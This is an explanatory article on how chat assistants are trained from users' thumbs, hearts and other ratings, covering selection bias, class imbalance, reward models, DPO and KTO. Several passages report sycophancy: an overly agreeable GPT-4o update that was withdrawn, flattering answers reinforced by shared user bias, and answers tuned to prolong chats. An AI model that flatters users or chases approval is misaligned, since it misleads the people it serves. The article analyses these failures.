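# Training chat assistants on users' thumbs and star ratings: noise, imbalance and the effect on alignment

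## What is a user rating, and how does a model learn from one?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a language model (a program that writes text piece by piece) that its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Most assistants have controls beside each answer that let users rate it. A user rating is any explicit label given this way, such as a thumbs up, a heart or a score of 2 out of 3. Developers use ratings to compare versions of a model and, in some cases, to train the next one. Ratings cost very little and come from real use, but they are also sparse, lopsided and sometimes wrong. Some of these faults only slow the model's learning, while others change what it learns to do. Telling them apart requires knowing something about how the training works.

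### The controls and what they record

The thumb is the most familiar control. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe ChatGPT's version in May 2023. Users could give each answer a thumb up or down, which opened a window for written comments and checkboxes about whether the answer was helpful, honest and harmless. Users who regenerated an answer could also mark the new one as better, worse or the same. In Meta's assistant, users hold a finger on a message and pick a heart, which Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, call a Love Reaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, occasionally shows a one-line survey about how the session is going, with the options 1, 2, 3 and dismiss.

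Some products also show two answers side by side. The forum post *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* quotes the question ChatGPT asks, "Which response do you prefer?" The user's choice is a comparison, a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better, and it carries different information from a thumb on a single answer.

Companies differ more in what they store than in the rating buttons they offer. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, a site for trying out Gemini models, lists the prompts and answers, any uploaded files, the rating or vote, written comments, the model and its settings, and, for a side-by-side vote, every option shown. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumb allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used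 for model training?*, the company stores a conversation rated with a thumb for up to five years, separates the user's identity from the feedback before using it, and may train on it. In the Gemini app, a user who has switched off saved activity but sends feedback also shares the last 24 hours of chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. By contrast, Anthropic's *Data policies* state that for the Claude Code survey, the company records only the number, keeps no transcript and cannot train on the survey response. The number alone would be of little use for training anyway, because it isn't linked to a particular answer.

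A training example needs a context, an answer and a label. Han and colleagues used up to ten turns of earlier conversation and the latest prompt as the context, followed by the model's answer and a binary label, which was 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. The label applies to the whole answer, so a developer cannot tell from it which sentence the user liked.

### From a label to a changed model

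Post-training is what developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes the sequence of steps that much later work builds on. OpenAI then used InstructGPT's methods, with slight changes, for ChatGPT.

The sequence begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to sample prompts. People then judge answers the model has produced, and developers use these judgements to train a reward model. This is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number predicting how people would judge an answer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm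 adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy at this stage because it assigns a probability to each possible answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores answers that no person has seen. If it has learned a wrong pattern from the labels, it applies that pattern to all of these answers.

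Training recipes have since grown. Lambert describes current recipes that include long stretches of reinforcement learning on problems a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and specialist models whose skills developers merge into one model. Learning from human preferences is now one part of post-training, used mostly for style and other qualities that are hard to specify. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines a similar process for ChatGPT, with fine-tuning on example answers followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. Users' thumbs ratings can be one of these signals, and the signals' relative weights shape the result.

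Reinforcement learning without any restraint would drive the policy towards whatever scores highest, including strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The policy is trained to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy π writes, r the reward and π₀ the reference model. E stands for the average over prompts and answers. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when policy and reference model agree, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. The number β sets the price of departure.

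This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into the average of r − β log(π/π₀). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of log(π/π₀) − r/β, which equals log(π / (π₀ · exp(r/β))). The expression π₀ · exp(r/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not add up to one. Dividing it by its sum over all possible answers, Z(x), makes it one. What remains to minimise is a KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

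π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99.3% of the time with β = 0.2.

In this formula, the odds between two answers to a prompt depend on the difference between their rewards, so an error that adds the same amount to every answer's reward has no effect. If people's dislike of taxes lowers the reward of every answer about them equally, the best policy for tax questions doesn't change. But if accurate answers score lower than rosy ones, the best policy shifts towards the rosy ones, and it shifts further when β is smaller. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, but they push the model in the same direction.

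Developers can also solve the same equation for the reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies this link between the reward and the best policy as the key idea of direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Later methods such as KTO and BCO do the same with single ratings.

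### Annotators compare, users judge

The labels in the standard recipe come from paid annotators. A developer writes detailed instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases, and a vendor finds people to follow them. Lambert estimates that a small contract costs around $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries, and expects the buyer to discard much of the early batches. The annotator typically sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. Some projects have asked for the strength of the preference on an eight-step scale, then recorded only which answer the annotator preferred.

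Users rate answers without instructions. They mostly see one answer, judge it by their own standards, and can ignore the buttons altogether. Han and colleagues see this as an advantage, because annotators' guidelines reflect what researchers think people want, and real users often have different goals and values. A user also knows the purpose of the question, which an annotator has to guess. But a developer can instruct annotators to look up a claim before approving it, and can't require users to do the same. The rating controls also limit the feedback users give. Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that ChatGPT's features encourage quick, individual verdicts on performance and discourage discussion among users.

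Comparisons and single labels also call for different mathematics. For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. To train the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so whatever the answers have in common cancels out, including the topic, the difficulty of the question and the judge's mood that day. As a result, a comparison doesn't show whether either answer was any good. Lambert likewise notes that the chosen answer may simply be the less incorrect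 one. In *Stupid Feature*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained of having to pick between two answers that were both totally wrong.

For a single answer with a label z of 1 or 0, the model outputs a probability p that the label is 1, and the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

−[z · log p + (1 − z) · log(1 − p)]

If the model predicts 0.9, the cross-entropy loss is 0.11 when the label is 1 and 2.30 when it is 0. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true share of positive labels among similar cases, so an answer that seven in ten raters would approve should get 0.7. Han and colleagues used cross-entropy for users' heart reactions and the Bradley-Terry loss for annotators' pairwise comparisons of helpfulness.

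In classifier-style training, a model learns to predict the label of one answer, and the prediction is then used as a reward or a filter. This doesn't automatically cancel out the effect of the topic, so a model that predicts hearts learns that some topics attract more of them, whatever the assistant writes. A pure topic effect should do little harm during reinforcement learning, because the policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt. But the reward model first has to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the answer, and there is little evidence for doing so because users rarely rate two answers to the same prompt.

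### Ways a rating can mislead

Many answers get no rating. A user might start cooking after getting a good recipe, or close the tab after getting a useless one, without rating either. In Han and colleagues' data, both answers count as 0. If the people who rate answers differ from those who don't, or if they rate on unusual occasions, the rated answers are not a random sample, which is called selection bias.

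One label can be much rarer than the other, which is called class imbalance. Users put hearts on about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's assistant, so a classifier that always predicts "no heart" is right about 99.9% of the time without learning anything about which answers people love.

Some labels are accidental and have little to do with the replies being rated. Ibrahim, in *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*, reported having to vote on whether a second reply was better than the first when the first had failed to load. Errors like this don't consistently favor one kind of reply, so they tend to average out with enough data.

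Some errors in user ratings are biased in one direction. Han and colleagues found that their reward model, trained on users' heart reactions, sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, because users tend not to react positively to a refusal even when it is appropriate. Collecting more hearts would only reinforce this bias. The bias affects the difference in score between two possible answers to the same prompt, and training uses that difference to update the policy.

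A correct label can also be too coarse. A bug fix that saves a programmer a week and a suggestion that saves ten seconds both get one thumbs up. A Likert scale has a few ordered, labelled steps, such as 1 for bad to 5 for excellent, so it can show such differences if people use the steps consistently.

### Liking, correctness and benefit

Even an accurate rating records only whether the user liked the answer, not whether the answer was correct or served the user. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers as separate things to weigh when choosing reward signals.

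Sometimes the quality of a response depends almost entirely on whether the user likes it. Lambert gives two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, and asks which is better, a question no reference book could settle. Other questions, such as who the president of the United States is, have a right answer, and a thumbs up on a wrong answer is a mistake. Users can rate correctness only if they already know the answer or check it, but when they do, their feedback can be valuable. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI combined ChatGPT users' reports of non-factual answers with further comparison data to train reward models, which made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to inventing facts.

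How much an answer benefits the user can differ from both how correct it is and how much the user likes it. A student who pastes in a homework problem may be pleased with the correct solution and learn nothing. A person told that a mole needs a doctor's attention may dislike an answer that was both correct and useful. After withdrawing an overly agreeable update to its GPT-4o model, OpenAI reported in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, not just whether the user liked the answer in the moment. Such measures are harder to collect than thumbs because the benefit of advice often becomes clear only weeks later and outside the chat, when few people will go back to correct their rating.

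## Who rates, and what do the missing ratings hide?

Most answers never get a rating, even from people who use the assistant regularly. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a sample of 372 developers who had each sent more than ten requests to a coding assistant inside Google. The developers gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two-thirds of the developers rated nothing.

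Ratings are similarly rare in other products. Meta's rate of heart reactions was 0.1%, which Han and colleagues accepted partly because hearts correlate with whether users come back. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where a model comments on research papers. Visitors liked 1.5% of its comments and disliked 1.0%. Criticism typed into the chat is also uncommon. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which just under 4% contained any feedback. These percentages have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable. The Google developers, for example, rated 0.6% of turns but 2% of conversations.

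People respond far more often when someone asks them to. In a small trial of an assistant for clinical geneticists, *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), eleven participants agreed to submit feedback after each completed analysis. They sent 96 submissions across 111 conversations, and every participant covered at least two-thirds of their own. A consumer app can't expect that rate, but it suggests that silent users often have an opinion and no reason to stop and record it, which is also how Nam and colleagues explain their figure. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of ChatGPT users, 78 respondents had not given feedback through the interface, and their most common reason was that they didn't know they could.

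### Who presses, and when

In the same survey, which 526 people completed in May 2023, daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak. The respondents were mostly young men, and the researchers had recruited many of them through a screening survey that asked about giving feedback, so they don't represent ChatGPT's users in general.

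Raters may also differ in what they use the assistant for. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) drew two samples of about 100,000 conversations each from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, one at random and one from conversations with at least one thumb. They based most of their analysis on the random sample because they suspected strong selection bias in the rated one. For example, people who do certain tasks might be harsher critics, and low scores for those tasks would reflect the raters as much as the answers.

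The mix of rated conversations can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with thumbs, from late 2024 to late 2025, for situations in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share of such conversations rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The study lists several possible causes, including a change in who gives feedback. As models improve, fewer people have reason to complain about basic failures, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings. Suppose that, of 1,000 rated conversations, 600 involve failed tasks and 40 carry a risk of distortion. If the failures fall by half and nothing else changes, the share with that risk rises from 4% to 5.7%.

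### How 80% satisfaction becomes 44% thumbs up

Suppose 100,000 people each get an answer and 80% are satisfied. Satisfied users rate the answer 0.2% of the time, and dissatisfied users, who have something to complain about, rate it 1% of the time. The developer receives 160 thumbs up from the 80,000 satisfied users and 200 thumbs down from the 20,000 dissatisfied ones. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of users were satisfied.

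Collecting more ratings won't correct the bias from who chooses to rate. Going from 360 ratings to 36,000 shrinks the margin of error from about five percentage points either way to half a point, but the estimate stays centered on the same wrong number.

The size of the distortion follows from a short formula. Let s be the share of users who are satisfied, a the chance that a satisfied user presses the button and b the chance that a dissatisfied one does. Then

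odds of a thumbs up among ratings = s/(1 − s) × a/b

Here the true odds are 4 to 1 and a/b is one-fifth, which gives 0.8 to 1, or 44%.

A change in a or b can therefore look like a change in quality. If a redesign makes the thumbs-up button easier to notice, and satisfied users start pressing it 0.4% of the time, the share of thumbs up rises from 44% to 62% with no change in the answers. The share can also fall when the model improves. Suppose the model now satisfies 85% of users, but the remaining 15% have come to expect more and complain 2% of the time. The share of thumbs up then falls from 44% to 36%.

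If a/b stays constant, however, comparisons between versions remain valid. A new version that satisfies 90% of users would get 64% thumbs up. The odds of a thumbs up rise from 0.8 to 1.8, a factor of 2.25, and the odds that a user is satisfied rise by the same factor, from 4 to 9. This may be why thumbs can rank tasks sensibly even when their overall level is wrong. Tomlinson and colleagues had a language model judge whether the assistant had completed the user's task in each of the randomly sampled conversations. Across types of work, these completion rates correlated strongly with the share of thumbs up in the rated sample (r above 0.75).

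For training, the formula separates a harmless bias from a harmful one. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on the rated answers only and uses its predicted log-odds of a thumbs up as the reward. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

reward = log(s/(1 − s)) + log(a/b)

If a/b depends only on the prompt, the second term is the same for every answer to that prompt, so it doesn't change the best policy. In that case, the developer has fewer ratings than they would like, but training on them still favours the right answers.

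If a/b depends on the answer, the policy learns something other than how to satisfy users. Imagine two answers to the same question, each satisfying 80% of readers. The first settles the matter, so most satisfied readers leave and only 0.1% of them press thumbs up. The second ends with a friendly question that keeps people in the chat, and 0.3% of its satisfied readers press thumbs up. If 1% of dissatisfied readers press thumbs down in both cases, thumbs up make up 29% of the first answer's ratings and 55% of the second's. Training would push the model towards the friendly question, even though it satisfied no more readers. These numbers are invented, but the behaviour is plausible. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, which it attributes to users often ending the conversation once they have what they want.

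### What ChatGPT users wrote next

Developers can learn about more users' satisfaction by analyzing their next messages instead of waiting for a thumb. At OpenAI, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) did this for *How People Use ChatGPT*, using a random message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. GPT-5 sorted the exchanges into good, bad and unknown, according to whether the user's next message expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. No person read the messages. Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025. OpenAI's public usage charts, *Signals individual data*, run to September 2026 but show topics and types of use rather than satisfaction.

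The ratio varied widely by topic, from above 7 for self-expression (including small talk, personal reflection and role play) to 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia (mostly making and analysing images). It was higher for requests for information or advice than for requests to produce something. The low multimedia ratio is probably real, because Bing Copilot's thumbs ratings showed a similar pattern, with visual design and data analysis receiving the lowest shares of positive ratings.

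The rise over time is harder to interpret because the mix of messages also changed. Between July 2024 and July 2025, technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5%, which would raise the overall ratio even if no answer improved, while multimedia grew from 2% to just over 7%, which would lower it.

This measure also misses users who didn't write again or showed no feeling when they did. In the Google data, a third of conversations ended after a single prompt, so there was no next message to read. Negative turns outnumbered positive ones, at about 7% and 1% of all turns, the reverse of the pattern for ChatGPT. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers have to point out a fault to get a better answer, while praise gets them nothing. The two studies covered different people and used different classifiers, and OpenAI has not published the prompt for its classifier, so the figures can't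 show which assistant pleased its users more.

It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether someone was satisfied. The OpenAI team compared its classifiers with human judgements of public chatbot conversations. According to a blog commentary on the study, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, there were 149 conversations, and the human annotators' agreement on interaction quality had a kappa of 0.13. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For Microsoft's completion measure, people judging whether the assistant had completed the task also agreed little, with a kappa of 0.25.

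The classifier's random errors matter less across a million messages than in any single one. If it is as likely to mistake good for bad as bad for good, every topic's ratio moves towards 1, and the true gap between self-expression and multimedia is wider than the reported one. A consistent error would be worse. For example, if the classifier mistakes a friendly tone for satisfaction, small talk will score well whatever the assistant writes.

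### Reweighting the ratings

When developers know which kinds of answer attract ratings, they can correct for it. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each rating in proportion to how unlikely it was. If a certain kind of answer gets a rating one time in 200, each rating of that kind stands for 200 answers. The estimate of the share of satisfied users is

(1/N) · Σ Tᵢ · zᵢ / eᵢ

where N is the number of answers, Tᵢ is 1 if answer i got a rating and 0 if not, zᵢ is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, and eᵢ is the propensity, the probability that an answer of this kind gets a rating. The average of Tᵢ is eᵢ, so dividing by eᵢ makes each answer count once on average. To train a model with these weights, the developer replaces zᵢ with the loss on answer i.

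If an assistant gives 10,000 users coding answers that satisfy 60% of them and 10,000 users recipes that satisfy 90%, true satisfaction is 75%. Suppose coders rate 2% of answers and cooks 0.5%, regardless of whether they are satisfied. That gives 200 coding ratings with 120 thumbs up, and 50 recipe ratings with 45 thumbs up. The raw share of thumbs up is 165 out of 250, or 66%. With a weight of 50 for each coding rating and 200 for each recipe rating, the thumbs up represent 6,000 and 9,000 satisfied users, together 75% of the 20,000 users.

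*Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes the method's known weaknesses in recommender systems, where it is common. The results depend heavily on accurate propensities, and large weights make the estimate unstable because a single accidental tap can stand for hundreds of people. A common remedy is clipping, which caps the weights but brings back some of the bias. In the example, capping the weights at 100 and dividing the total by the sum of the weights gives an estimate of 70%.

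A more basic problem arises when the chance of rating depends on satisfaction itself. If nothing in the logs distinguishes the satisfied from the dissatisfied among the 100,000 users, the developer can only use the overall rating rate of 0.36%. Every rating then gets a weight of about 278, and the weighted estimate is still 44%. The correct weights are 500 for a thumbs up and 100 for a thumbs down, but the developer can't calculate them without knowing how many of the users who left no rating were satisfied. Statisticians call such data missing not at random.

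The logs aren't enough to determine what share of users were satisfied. In them, 0.16% of users pressed thumbs up and 0.20% pressed thumbs down. Those rates would result if 80% of users were satisfied and dissatisfied users were five times as likely to press a button as satisfied ones (1% versus 0.2%). They would also result if only 40% were satisfied, with 0.4% of satisfied users and 0.33% of dissatisfied users pressing a button.

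Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, tried to model why users give no feedback. They study signals such as copying an answer, which can show approval but never disapproval. In their model, a user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act. People often copy facts they have looked up but rarely copy from a casual chat, even one they enjoy. The method trains one predictor of liking and another of acting, then divides each case without a signal among the possible explanations.

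Suppose the predictors estimate an 80% chance that the user likes an answer and a 10% chance that the user is inclined to act. The chance of a copy is then 8%, and the chance of silence is 92%. Among silent users, 72/92, or 78%, liked the answer. Silence lowers the estimate only from 80% to 78%, so the common shortcut of counting it as a dislike would be badly wrong here.

But a 10% chance of liking the answer and an 80% chance of acting on that also produce copies 8% of the time, and then only 2% of silent users liked the answer. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the probabilities assigned to the explanations are correct. They report that their reward models were accurate in tests on three public datasets, where they knew the true preferences and simulated which users would act. The developer of a real product doesn't know users' true preferences or how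 likely they are to act on them.

### Asking people at random

A developer can get the missing information by asking a random sample of users. Suppose it asks 1,000 of the 100,000 users whether the answer helped. If everyone replies, about 800 will say yes, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. Those thousand replies are more informative about overall satisfaction than a million voluntary ratings with an unknown bias.

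The sample also makes the thumbs already collected more useful. If 80% of users are satisfied and 0.16% of all users pressed thumbs up, then satisfied users press 0.2% of the time. The same calculation gives 1% for dissatisfied users, and the developer can use these rates to weight the thumbs correctly. It would have to repeat the calculation for different kinds of answer, such as refusals or very long replies, because differences in pressing rates between answers to the same prompt misdirect training.

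Some people will ignore the question. If half of the satisfied users and 70% of the dissatisfied reply, the developer gets 400 yeses and 140 noes, or 74% satisfied, which is much closer to the truth than 44%. The developer can also work out how wrong this figure might be. True satisfaction in the sample must lie between 40%, if all 460 silent users were dissatisfied, and 86%, if they were all satisfied. The same calculation for the voluntary thumbs gives a range from 0.16% to 99.8%.

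An occasional pop-up, like the one in Claude Code, is closer to this design than a permanent button is. Its main drawback is that it interrupts the user.

### What users can't say with a button

Even a perfect sample of users can only report what the controls let them express. On the paper-review website, researchers read the comments that users had disliked and found that about 71% were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for more detail. These faults need different fixes, but users had marked them all with the same click, so someone had to read the comments to tell them apart.

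Written feedback could make the distinction, but few people write it, and they tend to write about the same things. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 76% of respondents had given a thumb and 29% had written a comment. The writers mostly wanted to improve the system's performance. Raising a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives, even though OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT. Only 11% of the writers had received any reply or update from the company. The interface also didn't let users change their feedback after submitting it, so someone who approved legal advice and later learned it was wrong couldn't withdraw the rating.

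Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of chat assistants about why their feedback was so often vague, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural". They identified four barriers: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability is a barrier because users often can't check an answer.

They then built a version of the chat interface with six aids, each aimed at one of the barriers, and had 20 people complete one task with it and another with ordinary ChatGPT. People gave more and better feedback with the aids. The researchers suggest that such feedback could eventually make better training data, but they did not train a model on it.

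## How can a model be trained on single ratings instead of comparisons?

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer depends on how good the answer is and on how easy it is to satisfy people who make that kind of request. Most people who ask for a birthday message will like anything cheerful, while someone with a broken program will only like an answer that fixes it. Even if an assistant gives good and poor answers equally often for both kinds of request, users might approve 95% of its birthday messages and only 40% of its bug fixes.

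| Request | Answer | Users who approve | Log-odds of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday message | Good | 99% | 4.60 |
| Birthday message | Poor | 91% | 2.31 |
| Bug fix | Good | 60% | 0.41 |
| Bug fix | Poor | 20% | −1.39 |

Users approve the poor birthday message far more often than the good bug fix. If the two requests are equally common, the request explains 34% of the variation in the labels, the quality of the answer explains 9%, and the rest is chance.

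Comparisons avoid this problem because whatever two answers to the same prompt have in common cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. With log-odds as the score, the good answer scores 1.79 higher for the bug fix and 2.28 higher for the birthday message, so the gap in quality is similar for the two requests.

### The term that DPO cancels

The formula for the best policy, π = π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z, can be rearranged to give the reward:

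r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implied reward, which is positive if the policy gives an answer more often than the reference model did. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, so it is large for prompts where most answers please people. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss for a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂:

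−log σ( β log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)) )

With a single rating, Z(x) doesn't cancel, and nobody can calculate it directly because it involves every possible answer. In the example, with log-odds as the reward and β = 1, log Z is 4.00 for the birthday message and −0.13 for the bug fix. Subtracting log Z from the reward leaves 0.60 for the good birthday message and 0.54 for the good bug fix, so the two look about equally good. The methods for single ratings differ mainly in how they handle this term.

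### Fine-tuning on liked answers

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on only the answers that users liked. This is a basic form of reinforcement learning. The REINFORCE algorithm multiplies the gradient of log π(y|x) by the reward, so if liked answers have a reward of 1 and all others 0, only the liked answers contribute, and each contributes its ordinary fine-tuning gradient. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that the REINFORCE and fine-tuning updates point in the same direction. If some answers come from an older version of the model, the equivalence holds only if they are weighted to correct for the difference between the versions.

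With enough data, one round of this training multiplies each answer's probability by its approval rate, then rescales the results to add up to one. The good bug fix goes from 50% of answers to 75%. The good birthday message only goes from 50% to 52%, because users liked nearly all of the poor ones too. It would take about 13 rounds, each with fresh ratings, to reach 75%. The easy prompt slows learning here but doesn't push it in the wrong direction, because each prompt's probabilities are rescaled separately. Some of the training effort is still wasted. With 1,000 ratings for each request, 950 of the 1,350 liked answers are birthday messages, from which the model learns least.

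### A classifier as the reward

A classifier, such as the one Meta trained on users' heart reactions, also learns from the answers that users didn't like. Extra reward for an easy prompt does no harm in reinforcement learning as long as every answer to that prompt gets the same amount.

In practice, the classifier may attribute an effect of the prompt to the answer. Suppose 90% of birthday messages and 10% of bug fixes contain an exclamation mark, and the punctuation makes no difference to whether users approve. Across all the ratings, users approve 90% of answers with an exclamation mark and 46% of those without. A classifier that learns this pattern will give higher scores to bug fixes with exclamation marks, and reinforcement learning will produce more of them. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove the correlation. Correcting the error requires examples that don't fit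 the pattern, such as birthday messages without exclamation marks and bug fixes with them, which are rarer.

### Making pairs from single ratings

Developers can also pair liked answers with disliked ones and train on the pairs as if a user had compared them. This works well when users rate several results for the same request. *Lean Finder* (2025) describes a search tool for mathematical statements written in the proof language Lean. Users of the public website could vote individual results up or down, or choose between the tool's results and those of a rival. The developers combined these votes with judgements by GPT-4o into 1,154 examples, each with a query, a preferred statement and a rejected one, and trained the tool on them with a version of DPO.

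Chat users mostly see one answer at a time, so to form a pair, a developer has to take the liked and the disliked answer from different prompts. Pairing them at random would be a poor choice. If a developer pairs birthday messages with bug fixes and keeps the pairs in which users liked one and disliked the other, the birthday message is the liked answer in 97% of them. Z(x) also no longer cancels, because its value differs between the two prompts.

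*Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces the problem by giving more weight to pairs with similar prompts. A separate model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distance between two lists measures how different the prompts are. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024), which adapts the method to image generators, writes the loss for one pair as

−log σ( ω · (implied reward of liked answer − implied reward of disliked answer) )

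where ω shrinks exponentially as the distance grows. A liked fix for a sorting bug is therefore compared mainly with disliked fixes for similar bugs. This helps only if prompts on similar topics are also similarly easy to satisfy. A beginner's question and an expert's question can use the same words and draw very different ratings.

For unpaired data, *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) sorts the liked and disliked answers separately by reward, then compares answers of equal rank, regardless of their prompts. Training aims to make the liked answer's reward higher than the disliked answer's at every rank. If most of the liked answers are birthday messages and most of the disliked ones are bug fixes, much of the comparison is between topics.

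Developers who have a few real comparisons can also use them to label a larger set of unpaired answers. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) starts training on the comparisons, finds a reward threshold that separates winners from losers, and uses it to label the unpaired answers as good or bad. Training then gradually shifts towards these labels. A product that occasionally shows users two answers side by side could supply the comparisons.

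### KTO: gains and losses around a reference point

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a loss function that needs no paired comparisons. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size.

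In KTO the outcome is the implied reward of an answer, here without the factor β:

r = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

The reference point is the average implied reward of the policy's own answers, which is the KL divergence from the reference model:

z₀ = KL(π ‖ π₀)

The value of an answer then depends on its label:

- liked: v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀))
- disliked: v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r))

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D for liked answers and λ_U for disliked ones. These weights let a developer count one label more heavily, for example when it is rarer. The value v is high for a liked answer if the policy has raised its probability by more than z₀, and for a disliked answer if its implied reward is well below z₀. If the policy makes a liked answer more likely through a crude change that also alters many of its other answers, z₀ rises too and v hardly improves.

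Measuring z₀ exactly would mean generating many answers during training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt, average the log ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. Every example in the batch gets the same z₀, whether its prompt is easy or hard. The gradient calculation treats z₀ as a constant.

For each example, the gradient raises the probability of a liked answer or lowers that of a disliked one, with a strength of

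λ · β · σ(β(r − z₀)) · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

The table compares this strength with that of binary cross-entropy for a liked answer, leaving out λ and β.

| β(r − z₀) | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 0.007 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.007 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.007 |

When a liked answer is far above z₀, the policy has already learned to favour it, and both losses give it a gradient near zero. When a liked answer is far below z₀, the policy has learned to avoid it despite the thumbs up. Here the cross-entropy gradient is at its largest, while the KTO gradient is again near zero.

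Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO avoids fitting noise, such as an accidental thumbs up, because it learns little from mislabelled answers. Unlike noise-corrected losses, it doesn't need an estimate of how many labels are wrong. But it also learns little from correctly labelled answers that are difficult to fit. The paper suggests a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this underfitting.

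This protection is absent at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, so r and z₀ are zero and a wrong label has as much influence as a correct one. A wrong label loses influence only after other examples have moved the policy the other way, which happens with occasional mistakes but not with a bias that many users share. If thousands of users like flattering answers, their labels reinforce one another, r for those answers rises above z₀, and KTO eventually gives little weight to accurate but unwelcome answers.

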